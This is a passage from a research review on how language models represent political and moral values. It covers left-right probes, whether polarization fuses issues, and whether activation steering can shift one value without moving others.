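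The tools for this experiment exist. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) built an emotional direction from short first-person passages, added it at each model's middle layer, and compared it with other directions of equal strength. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) used a "good news" direction to steer neutral prompts in open models towards a positive tone. Venkatesh also found that negative outcomes affect early layers most and positive outcomes affect middle to late ones, so reversing the direction at a single layer could miss half the effect.

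The shared component among the moral foundations needs a similar control. Reblitz-Richardson proposes probes for positive and negative emotion, each with matched neutral sentences like those for the foundations. He has already trained a probe for sentiment, one of his six non-moral concepts, so a quick first check would be to measure its cosine with each foundation probe. A high cosine would suggest that much of what care, loyalty and sanctity share is emotional.

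## Does political polarization make a value easier to separate?

Polarization should make left and right easy to separate inside a model, but the issues within each camp hard to separate from each other. In a polarized country, someone who wants higher taxes on the rich will probably also want stricter gun laws and easier immigration, although none of these positions implies the others. The camps also use different words. In American politics, one side calls a tax on inheritances an "estate tax" and the other calls it a "death tax". A model that infers a writer's camp from the first paragraph can better predict the rest. But if views on taxes and guns nearly always go together, tracking them separately does little to improve the model's predictions.

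A short calculation shows how one change can do both. Suppose writers take positions on ten issues, each with a variance of 1, and the positions on any two issues correlate at r. The share of all the variation that lies along a single axis, from left on everything to right on everything, is

(1 + 9r) / 10

The difference between a writer's positions on two issues has a variance of 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the positions. As r rises from 0.1 to 0.8, this variance falls from 1.8 to 0.4, while the share of total variance along the common axis rises from 19% to 82%. A clean left–right direction is therefore no evidence that a model also separates equality, liberty and tradition from one another.

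### A direction for left and right

Models have a left–right direction. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for it using the 552 politicians in their data for the 2019–2021 US Congress. They asked three chat models (Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Vicuna-7b) for a statement by each politician and recorded the output of every attention head just before the statement began. They then trained a linear probe on each head's output to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

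For politicians outside the half used for training, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Averaging the predictions from the 32 best heads raised this to 0.87 in Llama-2, 0.86 in Mistral and 0.89 in Vicuna. Non-linear probes did no better overall, and probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

Party membership alone could account for most of these correlations, because the two parties' scores hardly overlap. If the parties are equal in size, three-quarters of the variance in rank lies between them, so a probe that sorted everyone correctly by party but ordered the members of each party at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.75. If the Llama-2 probes sort perfectly by party, their correlation of 0.87 implies a rank correlation of about 0.48 within each party, which is a moderate amount of information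 about who is more liberal or conservative than their colleagues.

The same probes also worked on news outlets without retraining. Kim and colleagues asked the three models for statements from 400 outlets and compared the probes' predictions with slant ratings by politically balanced panels. The correlations were 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72.

To test whether the direction affects what the models write, they added the probes' weights to the best heads while the models wrote about nine policy issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of 1,134 essays. On a small sample, its ratings had closely matched the average of ten people's ratings. The strength of the intervention correlated with the slant at 0.61 in Llama-2 and just under 0.40 in the other two models, and the intervention had some effect in the intended direction on every issue. When they steered Llama-2 to the right, its essay on immigration rejected "socialism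 or globalism" and its essay on same-sex marriage appealed to the Bible. The probes had been trained only on politicians' names and scores, yet changing a single direction shifted a whole set of policy positions.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, started from political texts instead of names. They trained probes on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, and the best of the 1,024 heads reached an accuracy of 0.90. They then used difference-of-means vectors to steer a quarter of the heads while the model answered the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The answers moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the English prompt.

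Directions from English texts also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But at the strength used for the main English results, steering towards liberal views made an average of 33 of the 62 Turkish answers unusable, and steering towards conservative views did the same to 26 of the Romanian ones. In English the average was never above 1.4. The shifts in Turkish and Romanian are therefore based on far fewer answers, though Slovenian had almost no unusable ones.

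### Party names, vocabulary or values?

A probe could get these results by recognising party names or partisan vocabulary, without detecting any value. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested part of this objection by giving models the same politicians' names in a task that had nothing to do with politics. The models only had to reverse the letters of each name. These are the best heads' correlations with the real scores:

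| Task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a statement by the politician | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Reverse the letters of the name | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A name alone therefore produces most of the signal, and the values in the bottom row are close to the 0.75 that perfect knowledge of party would give. The political task adds some signal and changes which heads predict best. The ranking of heads in the letter task correlated with the ranking in the political tasks at only 0.48 to 0.62, while the rankings for different Congresses correlated at 0.95 or more. Nourji concludes that the probes pick up ideology tied to particular politicians, not necessarily an abstract representation of ideology.

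The transfer to news outlets doesn't settle the matter either, because an outlet's name can bring up its reputation just as a politician's name does. Better evidence comes from essays that Kim and colleagues had models write without naming anyone. The probes leaned liberal where the text described the benefits of immigration and conservative where it described the problems. But Kim and colleagues give only a few examples and leave a systematic test for later, and the two kinds of passage also differ in vocabulary, which might explain the result.

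Steering can change an essay's vocabulary, and shift its slant rating a long way, without changing its policy position. Kim and colleagues gave Llama-2 a description of the ADVANCE Act, a US law promoting nuclear power that passed after the model's training data ended. Steering strength correlated at 0.48 with GPT-4o's ratings of the essays' slant. Yet in the printed examples, both the left-steered and right-steered essays support the law, the first with arguments about marginalized communities and the climate, the second with arguments about dependence on Russia and China. This may be accurate imitation, since politicians in both parties supported the law for different reasons.

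Vocabulary is less able to explain Gurgurov and colleagues' questionnaire results, because the model chose between agreeing and disagreeing, which left little room for style. The transfer between languages also rules out a direction that responds only to English words, though the direction could still respond to their equivalents in other languages.

According to Nourji's summary, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) found that a liberal–conservative direction carried over to detecting bias but not to simulating how people vote. This suggests that a text's slant and a person's political choices are partly separate inside models.

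A stricter check would use texts that argue for one side's position in the other side's vocabulary. One text might argue for higher taxes on the rich in the language of patriotism and family duty, and another for lower taxes in the language of compassion and inclusion. If a probe has found economic values rather than partisan style, it should classify both texts by their position on taxes despite the vocabulary.

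### Do the issues inside each camp fuse?

The evidence for fusion is mixed and depends on whether researchers look at directions or behaviour. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to split left and right into four dimensions in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*: equality against markets, global against national interests, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about each of 970 news headlines. They then looked for a direction for each dimension in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

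In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority correlated at 0.85. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17, so the model had almost separated the two dimensions. Polarization does not predict the early overlap, because Hu and colleagues class equality as left-wing and authority as right-wing. The overlap also links the opposite ends of the two dimensions, markets and liberty, which people defend in the same language of freedom. Hu and colleagues took each direction from the main axis of variation, so the positive correlation could come from an arbitrary choice of sign. However, their map of activations at layer 20 also shows texts about markets mixed with texts about liberty, which suggests that the overlap is real.

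The four separate directions contain information that a single left–right axis loses. A single left–right probe did about as well as the four specialised probes on statements like those in the training data, but its accuracy fell on statements from political questionnaires, while the accuracy of the specialised probes stayed high.

This is evidence that the dimensions are not completely fused, but they were easier to separate in these texts than they would be in real political writing. GPT-4o wrote each statement to fit a definition such as "equality" or "market", and each dimension had its own topics, such as taxes for the economic one and guns for the civil one. Real partisan articles often mix several dimensions.

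Issues appear much more strongly coupled when a model is trained on one of them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four open models on right-leaning answers about one of six topics: crime, race, the economy, immigration, gender or science. They then scored the models' positions on the other topics from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The models started mostly on the left and moved right on topics that were not in the fine-tuning data.

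To find out why, they compared left-trained and right-trained versions of each model and picked out the neurons whose activations differed most. About 4.35% of all neurons were general, meaning they differed strongly whichever topic the training covered, and only 0.65% were specific to a topic. Copying the general neurons' activations from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on their own topic.

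They then repeated the training with the general neurons frozen. The table gives the typical shift on other topics in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training topic | Ordinary training | General neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Freezing the same number of random neurons did not help. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report a 20.6% reduction for this model, but that appears to be the absolute drop in the average, from 0.63 to 0.42, which is a relative drop of a third. Most of the transfer remained, so the shared neurons they identified explain only part of the coupling.

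The transfer could happen even if the model has separate directions for crime and immigration. A model trained on hundreds of conservative answers about crime may learn to answer as a conservative would, which would change its answers on every topic. Polarization makes this a reasonable generalization, because writers who hold conservative views on crime usually hold them on other issues too. The views would then be entangled in the model's representation of the speaker rather than in its representations of the issues.

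Commercial models behave in a similar way when a prompt assigns them a persona. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with twelve personas that each pushed on only one axis, such as economics or social authority. The models answered a 70-item questionnaire ten times under each persona and ten times without one, producing 63,700 answers. Personas that pushed on one axis also shifted answers on the other. The answers clustered around left-wing economics with progressive social views and right-wing economics with traditional ones, and few landed in the mixed quadrants. In two smaller trials, the models still favoured the usual combinations when the prompt explicitly asked for a mixture.

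Some of this coupling may come from the materials. Answers to this kind of questionnaire can count towards several axes at once, so the scores are not independent. The personas are also long and vivid, and the most authoritarian one describes human nature as dangerous and sinful, which brings in religion as well as authority. The trials with mixed personas are better evidence because the models were clearly told to separate the coupled values.

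### When a moral value brings its politics with it

Moral values can also be tied to political positions. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), Yuan, Ma and colleagues gave 12 models answers to a moral questionnaire and presented them as the model's own. The answers either endorsed or rejected one value. The models then took the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to 10. The table gives the average difference in scores between endorsing and rejecting each value. Positive numbers mean that endorsing the value moved models to the economic right or towards authoritarian views.

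| Value | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 |
| Utilitarianism | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 |

If we draw each row as an arrow, care and fairness point in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine of nearly 1, and so do loyalty and authority. The values within each pair therefore differ only in the strength of their average effect on politics. The cosine between care and authority is −0.83, rather than the −1 that a single left–right axis would give, because care and fairness mostly affect economic answers, while loyalty and authority mostly affect social ones.

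The two ethical theories in the table, utilitarianism (which judges acts by their overall benefit) and deontology (which judges them by duties and rules), are not obviously tied to a political party. On average they moved the models less than any of the five moral foundations, which fits the idea that values carry more political weight when a political camp has adopted them. However, Yuan and colleagues conveyed the theories through dilemmas and the foundations through a questionnaire, so the two are only roughly comparable.

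The contrast between endorsing and rejecting a value may also exaggerate the effects. Few people of any party say that compassion doesn't matter, so a persona that rejects care is unusual, and the models may have given it harsh economic views for that reason. Comparing personas with strong and moderate concern for care would better reflect how real voters differ.

### Each camp has its own arrangement

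Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found that the overlap between two directions, even within one model and layer, changes with the political camp the model is imitating. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat, a conservative Republican or a helpful assistant, or gave it no such instruction. Under each condition, they recorded activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative, from pairs of opposite terms.

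With no instruction, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis had almost no correlation with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). The model placed words on the liberal side closer to "good" when instructed to respond as a liberal Democrat (a correlation of 0.75), and words on the conservative side closer to "good" when instructed to respond as a conservative Republican (0.79).

Each persona favoured its own side, as expected, but less obvious relations also changed between personas. "Collective" as opposed to "individual" had a cosine of 0.29 with "good" under the liberal persona, but the two were almost perpendicular under the conservative one. "Hard" as opposed to "soft" had a cosine of 0.39 with "conservative" under the conservative persona, but only 0.08 under the liberal one.

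These changes probably come from the training text. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated how the cosine between each pair of axes differed between the liberal and conservative personas. Across eight models from four families, these differences correlated between models at 0.84 on average. The researchers also trained simple word models separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between those two sets of word models correlated with the persona differences at 0.64 on average. The language models therefore seem to have learned how each camp connects its concepts, and a short prompt is enough to switch between the two arrangements.

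This suggests that polarization can both separate and entangle two concepts in the same model. Politics and goodness become entangled when the model adopts a camp. If one camp associates "liberal" with "good" and the other associates it with "bad", the two associations may cancel out when the model isn't imitating either, leaving a political axis that has little to do with goodness. Training models to be neutral could have the same effect, and all eight were instruct models, so comparing them with base models would help tell these explanations apart.

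Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and for morality on uncontroversial statements, with no persona assigned to the model. When they applied the probes to controversial statements under the political personas, their ratings took on a political slant.

### Comparing issues, countries and periods

None of these studies measures polarization and relates it to separability, but several comparisons come close to doing so. Kim and colleagues found that steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion and least reliable on free speech and trust in science. They suggest that this is because immigration and abortion attract a wider range of positions. The rest of the ranking fits less well, because steering was less reliable on gun control and climate change, which divide the US parties sharply, than on social media regulation.

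Kim and colleagues also applied the probes trained on members of the US Congress to 411 parties worldwide, using left–right scores derived from party manifestos. The overall correlation in Llama-2 was 0.53, well below the 0.87 for US politicians. The researchers warn that a linear left–right axis may work less well where politics is less polarized, but the correlation was 0.92 in New Zealand and Australia and 0.88 in Canada, all of which most observers consider less polarized than the US. It was weak or negative in some other countries. The amount of English-language text about a country seems to explain these differences better than polarization does, although each country has too few parties for its correlation to be reliable.

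The US parties moved further apart between 1999 and 2021, and Nourji's data allow a comparison across that period. In all three models, the probes did best on the most recent Congress, where the best head's correlation was 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the average for the three Congresses of 1999–2005. We would expect an increase if polarization made the value easier to separate, but this one is tiny, and it could also arise because recent politicians probably appear more often in web text.

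The gap between Congress and the European Parliament is much larger. For the 695 members who sat in the European Parliament between 1999 and 2004, the best heads reached only 0.42 in Llama-2, 0.67 in Llama-3.1 and 0.46 in Qwen2.5. Nourji suggests that this is because English-language text mentions these politicians less often, much of the writing about them is in other languages, and the European left–right scale may not match the American one. The time period can't be the main reason, since the probes did well on the Congresses of the same years. The comparison also favours Congress because a probe can get most of its score there by identifying which of two parties a member belongs to, while the European Parliament has more groups, which the probe has to put in order.

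The rankings of attention heads for the European Parliament and the latest Congress were still very similar, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. The models seem to use many of the same heads for both, so the European result looks like a weaker version of the same signal.

Bućan and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Cintas and others found that liberal and conservative personas occupy more distinct regions of activation space than personas based on competing ethical frameworks. We would expect this if polarization makes values easier to separate. But people write far more about liberals and conservatives than about utilitarians, so how often each appears in the training text could explain the result just as well.

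### A direct test of polarization

A controlled test would use the same passages in every version of the training text and change only who appears to have written them. Researchers could collect short passages that each take a side on one of ten issues, with equal numbers on both sides. They would combine the passages into longer posts attributed to invented authors. In the polarized version, each author belongs to a camp and 90% of their passages take that camp's side. In the unpolarized version, the sides are mixed at random, so an author's view on taxes doesn't predict their view on guns.

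With 90% agreement, an author's positions on any two issues correlate at (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. By the formula at the start, the left–right axis would account for 68% of the variation between authors, up from 10% in the unpolarized version. Every passage would appear equally often in both versions, so a difference between the resulting models could not be due to frequency or wording.

To test the role of vocabulary, the researchers would make a second pair of versions, rewriting the passages so that both sides use the same terms, such as "inheritance tax" in place of "estate tax" and "death tax". Existing models have already learned the real camps, so the researchers would train small models from scratch on all four versions, after removing political writing from the rest of the text.

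To test for a general left–right direction, researchers would train a probe on five issues and try it on the other five. The probe should work in the polarized models and fail in the unpolarized ones, unless left-wing positions share something besides the people who hold them. To test for fusion, they would measure how far the directions for taxes and guns overlap, and whether steering one changes the other. The most informative test texts would come from authors with mixed views, such as someone who wants higher taxes on the rich and fewer restrictions on guns. If polarization fuses the issues, the polarized models should make more errors about these authors' views.

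An easier test would be to train some small models on congressional speech from a period when the parties' positions overlapped, and others on the same amount of recent speech. Language and topics have also changed, so researchers would need to compare issues that became partisan between the two periods with issues that did not. If polarization matters, the directions for the newly partisan issues should be closer together in the models trained on recent speech, while the directions for the other issues should be about as far apart in both sets of models.

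## Can a rare or subtle value be steered without moving others?

Steering a model towards loyalty can fail in two ways. The model may not become more loyal, or it may become more deferential to authority as well. How cleanly loyal and disloyal examples separate inside the model predicts fairly well whether steering will have the intended effect, but it predicts poorly which other values will change.

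### Predicting whether steering works

Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat towards 36 behaviours and personality traits. Each dataset consists of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. He appended each answer to its question, recorded the activation at the answer token, and computed the steering vector as the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer over 250 questions. On 500 new questions, he then measured how far adding this vector shifted the model's preference towards the answer that shows the behaviour.

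Steering had larger effects and backfired less often for behaviours with a higher separation index d' along the difference-of-means line. On average, it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar relationship in six newer models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They used a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the difference of means, μ, by the total variance within the two groups of activations:

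SNR = |μ|² / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples)

The ratio had an overall correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. In individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. It was still 0.74 after adjusting for either dataset differences or layer differences.

Part of this correlation comes from the steering method. Both studies add multiples of the raw difference of means, so a dataset with a longer vector gets a stronger push, and a longer vector also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. But on the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, with one model as the exception. Vector length also can't easily explain why steering backfires more often for some behaviours, since a stronger push should enlarge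 an effect without reversing it.

These results seem to conflict with those for moral foundations and Chinese social values, where separability predicted steering poorly. The choice of test texts may explain some of the conflict. Braun and Bhattarai and Alhanai used the same kind of multiple-choice question to measure separation and to test steering. Yu and colleagues measured separation on Reddit posts but tested steering on a questionnaire, and a direction can work on one kind of text and fail on another. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of dilemma for both, but their method sometimes applied no steering.

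### Why a faint value moves weakly or backwards

A difference of means averages the differences between paired answers, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose ten pairs of loyal and disloyal answers differ along a single line, seven by +1 and three by −1. The average is 0.4, so the vector is short, and adding it pushes three of the ten cases the wrong way.

Braun measured how much the differences between answers cancel when they are averaged to make a steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the individual differences are equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is 1 divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least.

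The vector may also point in the wrong direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the target feature's true direction and added other randomly chosen features as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. A low ratio therefore suggests that the steering vector is mostly noise.

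The ratio had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how far the features' directions overlapped, so a high ratio does not mean that steering will leave other features unchanged. The simulation also left out co-occurrence, because the other features were equally common in the positive and negative examples. When labels correlate, the ratio can rise while the direction gets worse. In the earlier example with 200 texts about care and fairness, the correlation between the labels makes the difference of means about 12% longer and reduces the variance within each group. Both changes raise the ratio, even though the care direction tilts towards fairness.

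A value that is hard to steer could still be clearly present in the model, but Braun's classifier result doesn't show this. He found that a trained classifier separated positive from negative activations almost completely, even for behaviours whose activations overlapped heavily along the difference-of-means line. However, he tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations he trained it on. With 4,096 dimensions, a classifier could separate that many activations even if their labels were random.

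### From overlap to spillover

Suppose we have K directions, d₁ to d_K, each of length 1, and add an amount αₖ of each. The total push is α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …, and it changes the reading along direction j by

α₁(dⱼ·d₁) + α₂(dⱼ·d₂) + …

The products dⱼ·dₖ are the cosines in the Gram matrix G, so we can write all the changes at once as Gα. If w lists the changes we want, a plain push sets α = w and produces Gw instead of w. To get exactly w, we solve Gα = w:

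α = G⁻¹w

With two directions at a cosine of c, the corrected coefficients for moving only the first are 1/(1 − c²) and −c/(1 − c²).

If the care and fairness directions have a cosine of 0.7, pushing by 1 along the care direction also raises the fairness reading by 0.7. The corrected push adds 1.96 times the care direction and subtracts 1.37 times the fairness direction. The care reading then rises by 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1, and the fairness reading changes by 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0.

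The correction makes the push longer. What care and fairness share cancels out, so only the part of the care direction perpendicular to fairness is left, and we have to amplify it. The length of the push becomes 1/√(1 − c²):

| Cosine | Leak from a plain push | Corrected coefficients | Length of corrected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.07 and −0.28 | 1.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.96 and −1.37 | 1.40 |
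| 0.87 | 0.87 | 4.11 and −3.58 | 2.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10.26 and −9.74 | 3.20 |

The care and fairness probes in OLMo-2 1B have a cosine of 0.26, so a push has to be only slightly longer to move the care reading as far without moving the fairness reading. At a cosine of 0.95, it would have to be 3.2 times as long, and strong pushes damage the text. If we kept the push at its original length, the care reading would move only 0.31 times as far.

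Pan and colleagues, who proposed this correction, also describe a compromise that adds a small number β to each diagonal entry of G before inverting it. At a cosine of 0.95 and β = 0.1, the fairness reading moves 48% as far as the care reading, compared with 95% when there is no correction. To move the care reading by the same amount, the push has to be 1.8 times as long as an uncorrected one, compared with 3.2 times under the full correction. They calculated this trade-off for their own directions but did not test how it affects a model's answers.

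These guarantees apply only to readings at one layer. Experiments would have to show whether the correction also reduces spillover in what a model writes, especially since Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly.

### The correction on climate questions

Pan and colleagues tested whether one value can be steered without moving others, using their climate questions and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They steered with the persona directions described earlier. The two most similar directions, for social justice and future ethics, had a cosine of 0.87. They steered towards one of the four values at a time on 200 questions, and DeepSeek judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer put more emphasis on each of the four values. A tie counts as half a win for the steered answer, so steering that changes nothing scores 50%.

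Without the correction, the steered answer won 55.2% of comparisons on the target value and 49.4% on the other values, a net effect of 5.9 points after rounding. With the correction, it won 56.8% and 42.9%, a net effect of 14.0 points.

The gain is statistically significant, but most of it did not come from removing spillover. The plain push had already left the other values at chance on average, although a rise in one could hide a fall in another. Of the 8.1 points gained, only 1.6 came from more emphasis on the target. The other 6.5 came from pushing the other values below chance, so corrected answers emphasised them less than unsteered answers did. The plain push is therefore better for leaving the other values alone, since it left them 0.6 points from chance rather than 7.1.

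The geometry does not predict this fall, because the correction is supposed to leave the other readings unchanged. One possibility is that subtracting the component that all four directions share makes answers less opinionated in general. The results for each value, which count individual votes by the judge rather than majorities of three, also differ widely:

| Target value | Target, plain | Target, corrected | Others, plain | Others, corrected |
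|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 59.9% | 64.8% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Technology and economics | 51.9% | 53.1% | 49.9% | 40.1% |
| Social justice | 52.7% | 59.4% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| Future ethics | 55.0% | 50.9% | 49.2% | 46.3% |

Factual accuracy is the only value for which the correction raised the target and left the other values near chance. For future ethics, it removed most of the intended effect. This is a risk whenever a direction lies close to another value's direction, because the correction may subtract the part that produced the steering effect.

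People also checked a sample of 240 comparisons, and their results differed somewhat from DeepSeek's. When asked about the target value, they chose the steered answer 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. When asked about other values, they chose it 14% of the time with the correction and 12% without it. These results support a stronger effect on the target, which was the smaller part of the gain in DeepSeek's results. They can't confirm that the other values fell, because the percentages don't distinguish a tie from a preference for the unsteered answer.

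Some of the gain may also come from pushing harder. The overlaps that Pan and colleagues report imply that the corrected push for social justice is a little over twice as long as the plain one, unless they rescaled it. When they raised the strength setting from 26 to 45 in a smaller test on 20 questions, the net effect of the plain push rose from 4.4 to 11.7 points. The corrected push scored 10.4 at 26 and 32.7 at 45. It beat the plain push at every strength they tried, but they warn that results from so few questions can swing by ten points.

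### What the correction cannot supply

The benefit was smaller in two larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the net effect of the persona directions rose from 1.2 to 4.0 points, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 2.5 to 7.2. In Qwen, steering towards future ethics raised the other values more than future ethics itself, for a net effect of −7.9 points, and the correction lowered it to −11.2. Removing a direction's overlap with other directions won't add content specific to a value if the direction had little to begin with.

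A second test used four values from medical ethics. The correction raised the average net effect from 2.5 to 14.2 points, but most of the gain came from reliance on evidence, which rose from −2.7 to 32.6. The effect for duties of care fell from 10.3 to 5.7, although that change could be due to chance. Reliance on evidence is the least similar to the other three values, so the correction helped most with the value that was already easiest to separate.

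Separating the directions for two related values can also work against a user who wants both to rise. When Pan and colleagues asked for equal amounts of social justice and future ethics, the plain push had a net effect of 15.5 points and the corrected push only 3.5.

Asking the model to emphasize a value works about as well as corrected steering. The instruction "Please emphasize social equity and fairness in your response", and its equivalents for the other values, had an average net effect of 16.9 points, which is not significantly different from the 14.0 for corrected steering. The effect depends a lot on the wording. On the first 50 questions, this wording scored 12.6, a more detailed instruction 21.5, and a persona 29.2, compared with 15.3 for corrected steering.

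The two methods also work well together. On 100 questions, the simple instruction scored 17.1 and corrected steering scored 12.9, while the instruction combined with corrected steering at half strength scored 27.7. The combination produced text about as fluent as corrected steering alone. An instruction is therefore the natural starting point for a value that a user can describe in words, and steering is useful mostly as an addition or when fine control over strength matters.

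### Do detecting and steering need different directions?

Pan and colleagues find that their probe and persona directions barely align, and conclude that models detect values in one part of activation space and express them in another. If that were true in general, a clean probe for a rare value would not help steer it.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The paper reports that the cosines between the two kinds of direction are no higher than for random directions, but the cosine for factual accuracy was 0.093. Random cosines in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so this overlap is small but about six standard deviations from zero, which is too far to be chance.

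The two kinds of direction also come from different comparisons. The probes distinguish questions that involve social justice from questions that don't, while the persona directions distinguish a model playing an advocate from one that isn't, on the same questions. A model could well represent the topic of a question and the stance of an answer differently, so the directions could differ even if detecting and steering a value don't require different ones. A fairer test would train a probe to distinguish persona activations from neutral ones and then steer with that probe's direction.

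Two nearly perpendicular directions can also have similar effects. Braun computed steering vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and an appended answer. For the same behaviour, the average cosine between vectors from two kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the pair. Yet the vectors from all seven kinds steered about equally well on average, and mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours.

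The climate probes also steered the 3B model about as well as the uncorrected persona directions did. When GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek as the judge on 50 questions, the probes had a larger effect, at 8.1 points against 3.8. Both had almost no effect on the 8B model.

The probe directions also test whether overlap causes spillover. In this experiment, the persona directions overlapped far more than the probe directions, but average spillover was practically the same. The other values came out at 49.7% with the probes and 49.4% with the uncorrected persona directions. If overlap were the main cause, the persona directions should have spilled over much more.

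### Which judgments respond

Steering seems to work best on questions where the value is relevant and the answer is still open. In the climate experiment, corrected steering had an average net effect of 21.5 points on questions that already involved the target value and 8.2 on the rest. For technology and economics, the figures were 27.7 and 5.4.

*BACH-V*'s experiments support the same conclusion. They cover six open models and ten values, including patriotism, equality and courage, along with satiety and rest, which are not moral foundations. The researchers trained probes on short explanations of each value and steered along the probe directions at three levels. At the abstract level, the model judged whether an explanation related to a value. At the concrete level, it judged whether a story about an event related to a value. At the third level, it chose between two actions.

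Steering changed the models' judgments about events and their choices of action, but not their judgments about abstract explanations. In one story, a baker adds an extra bun to soldiers' orders because his own son is serving. When asked whether the story was about patriotism, Qwen3-8B answered no without steering and yes when steered strongly towards patriotism. In a decision test, a student is having dinner with a friend from a country that has tense relations with the student's own. Steering towards patriotism changed Llama-3-8B's choice from discussing the conflict openly to stressing the good points of the student's country.

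*BACH-V* suggests that abstract values may work as "stable anchors" that steering can't easily shift. A simpler explanation is that the researchers removed events on which the model's answer was already close to certain, but did not do the same for the abstract explanations, where most answers were near 0% or 100%.

Steering of a fixed strength changes a probability less when it is already close to 0% or 100%. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes", a probability of 50% becomes 73%, but 99% becomes 99.6% and 1% becomes 2.7%. If half the abstract texts start at 99% and half at 1%, their average moves only from 50% to about 51%. Steering could therefore shift the log-odds equally at both levels and still appear to fail on the abstract texts. *BACH-V* also mentions these extreme answers as a reason for the result. A test on equally uncertain texts at every level would show whether anything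 else is needed to explain it.

Some of the changed answers also raise doubts about what steering affects. One story is about a scientist whose persistence was driven "not by courage" but by her ego. When steered towards courage, Qwen3-8B answered that the story was related to courage because the word appeared in it. Steering may have made the model more responsive to the topic, or more likely to say yes, without improving its grasp of the value. The choices between two actions are better evidence because saying yes isn't an option. But *BACH-V* reports the effect of steering only on the intended value, so it doesn't show whether steering towards courage also raises patriotism.

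### A value with few examples and a faint signal

Rarity alone may not prevent steering. In a version of Pan and colleagues' climate experiment with eight values, corrected steering had its largest net effect, 36.0 points, on present-day equity. Only 18% of the questions involved that value when they were labeled with the original list of twelve values. For factual accuracy, which 91% involved, the effect was −3.7. Across all eight values, the rank correlation between how common a value was and how well corrected steering worked is about −0.79, plausibly because an answer already full of facts has little room to become more factual. However, there were only 50 questions, and merging the twelve values into eight may have changed some of the shares. The shares also describe only the questions, and a value that is rare in the training text may be harder to steer.

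A faint signal is a bigger problem because it raises the number of examples needed. Let R be the length of a typical difference between paired texts divided by the length of the true average. If the errors are independent, a difference of means from n pairs has a cosine with the true direction of about

1 / √(1 + (R² − 1)/n)

Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes 28 pairs when R = 2, as for Braun's most steerable behaviours. It takes about 140 pairs when R = 4 and more than 900 when R = 10. This fits Braun's finding that about 150 pairs gave a stable direction for most behaviours.

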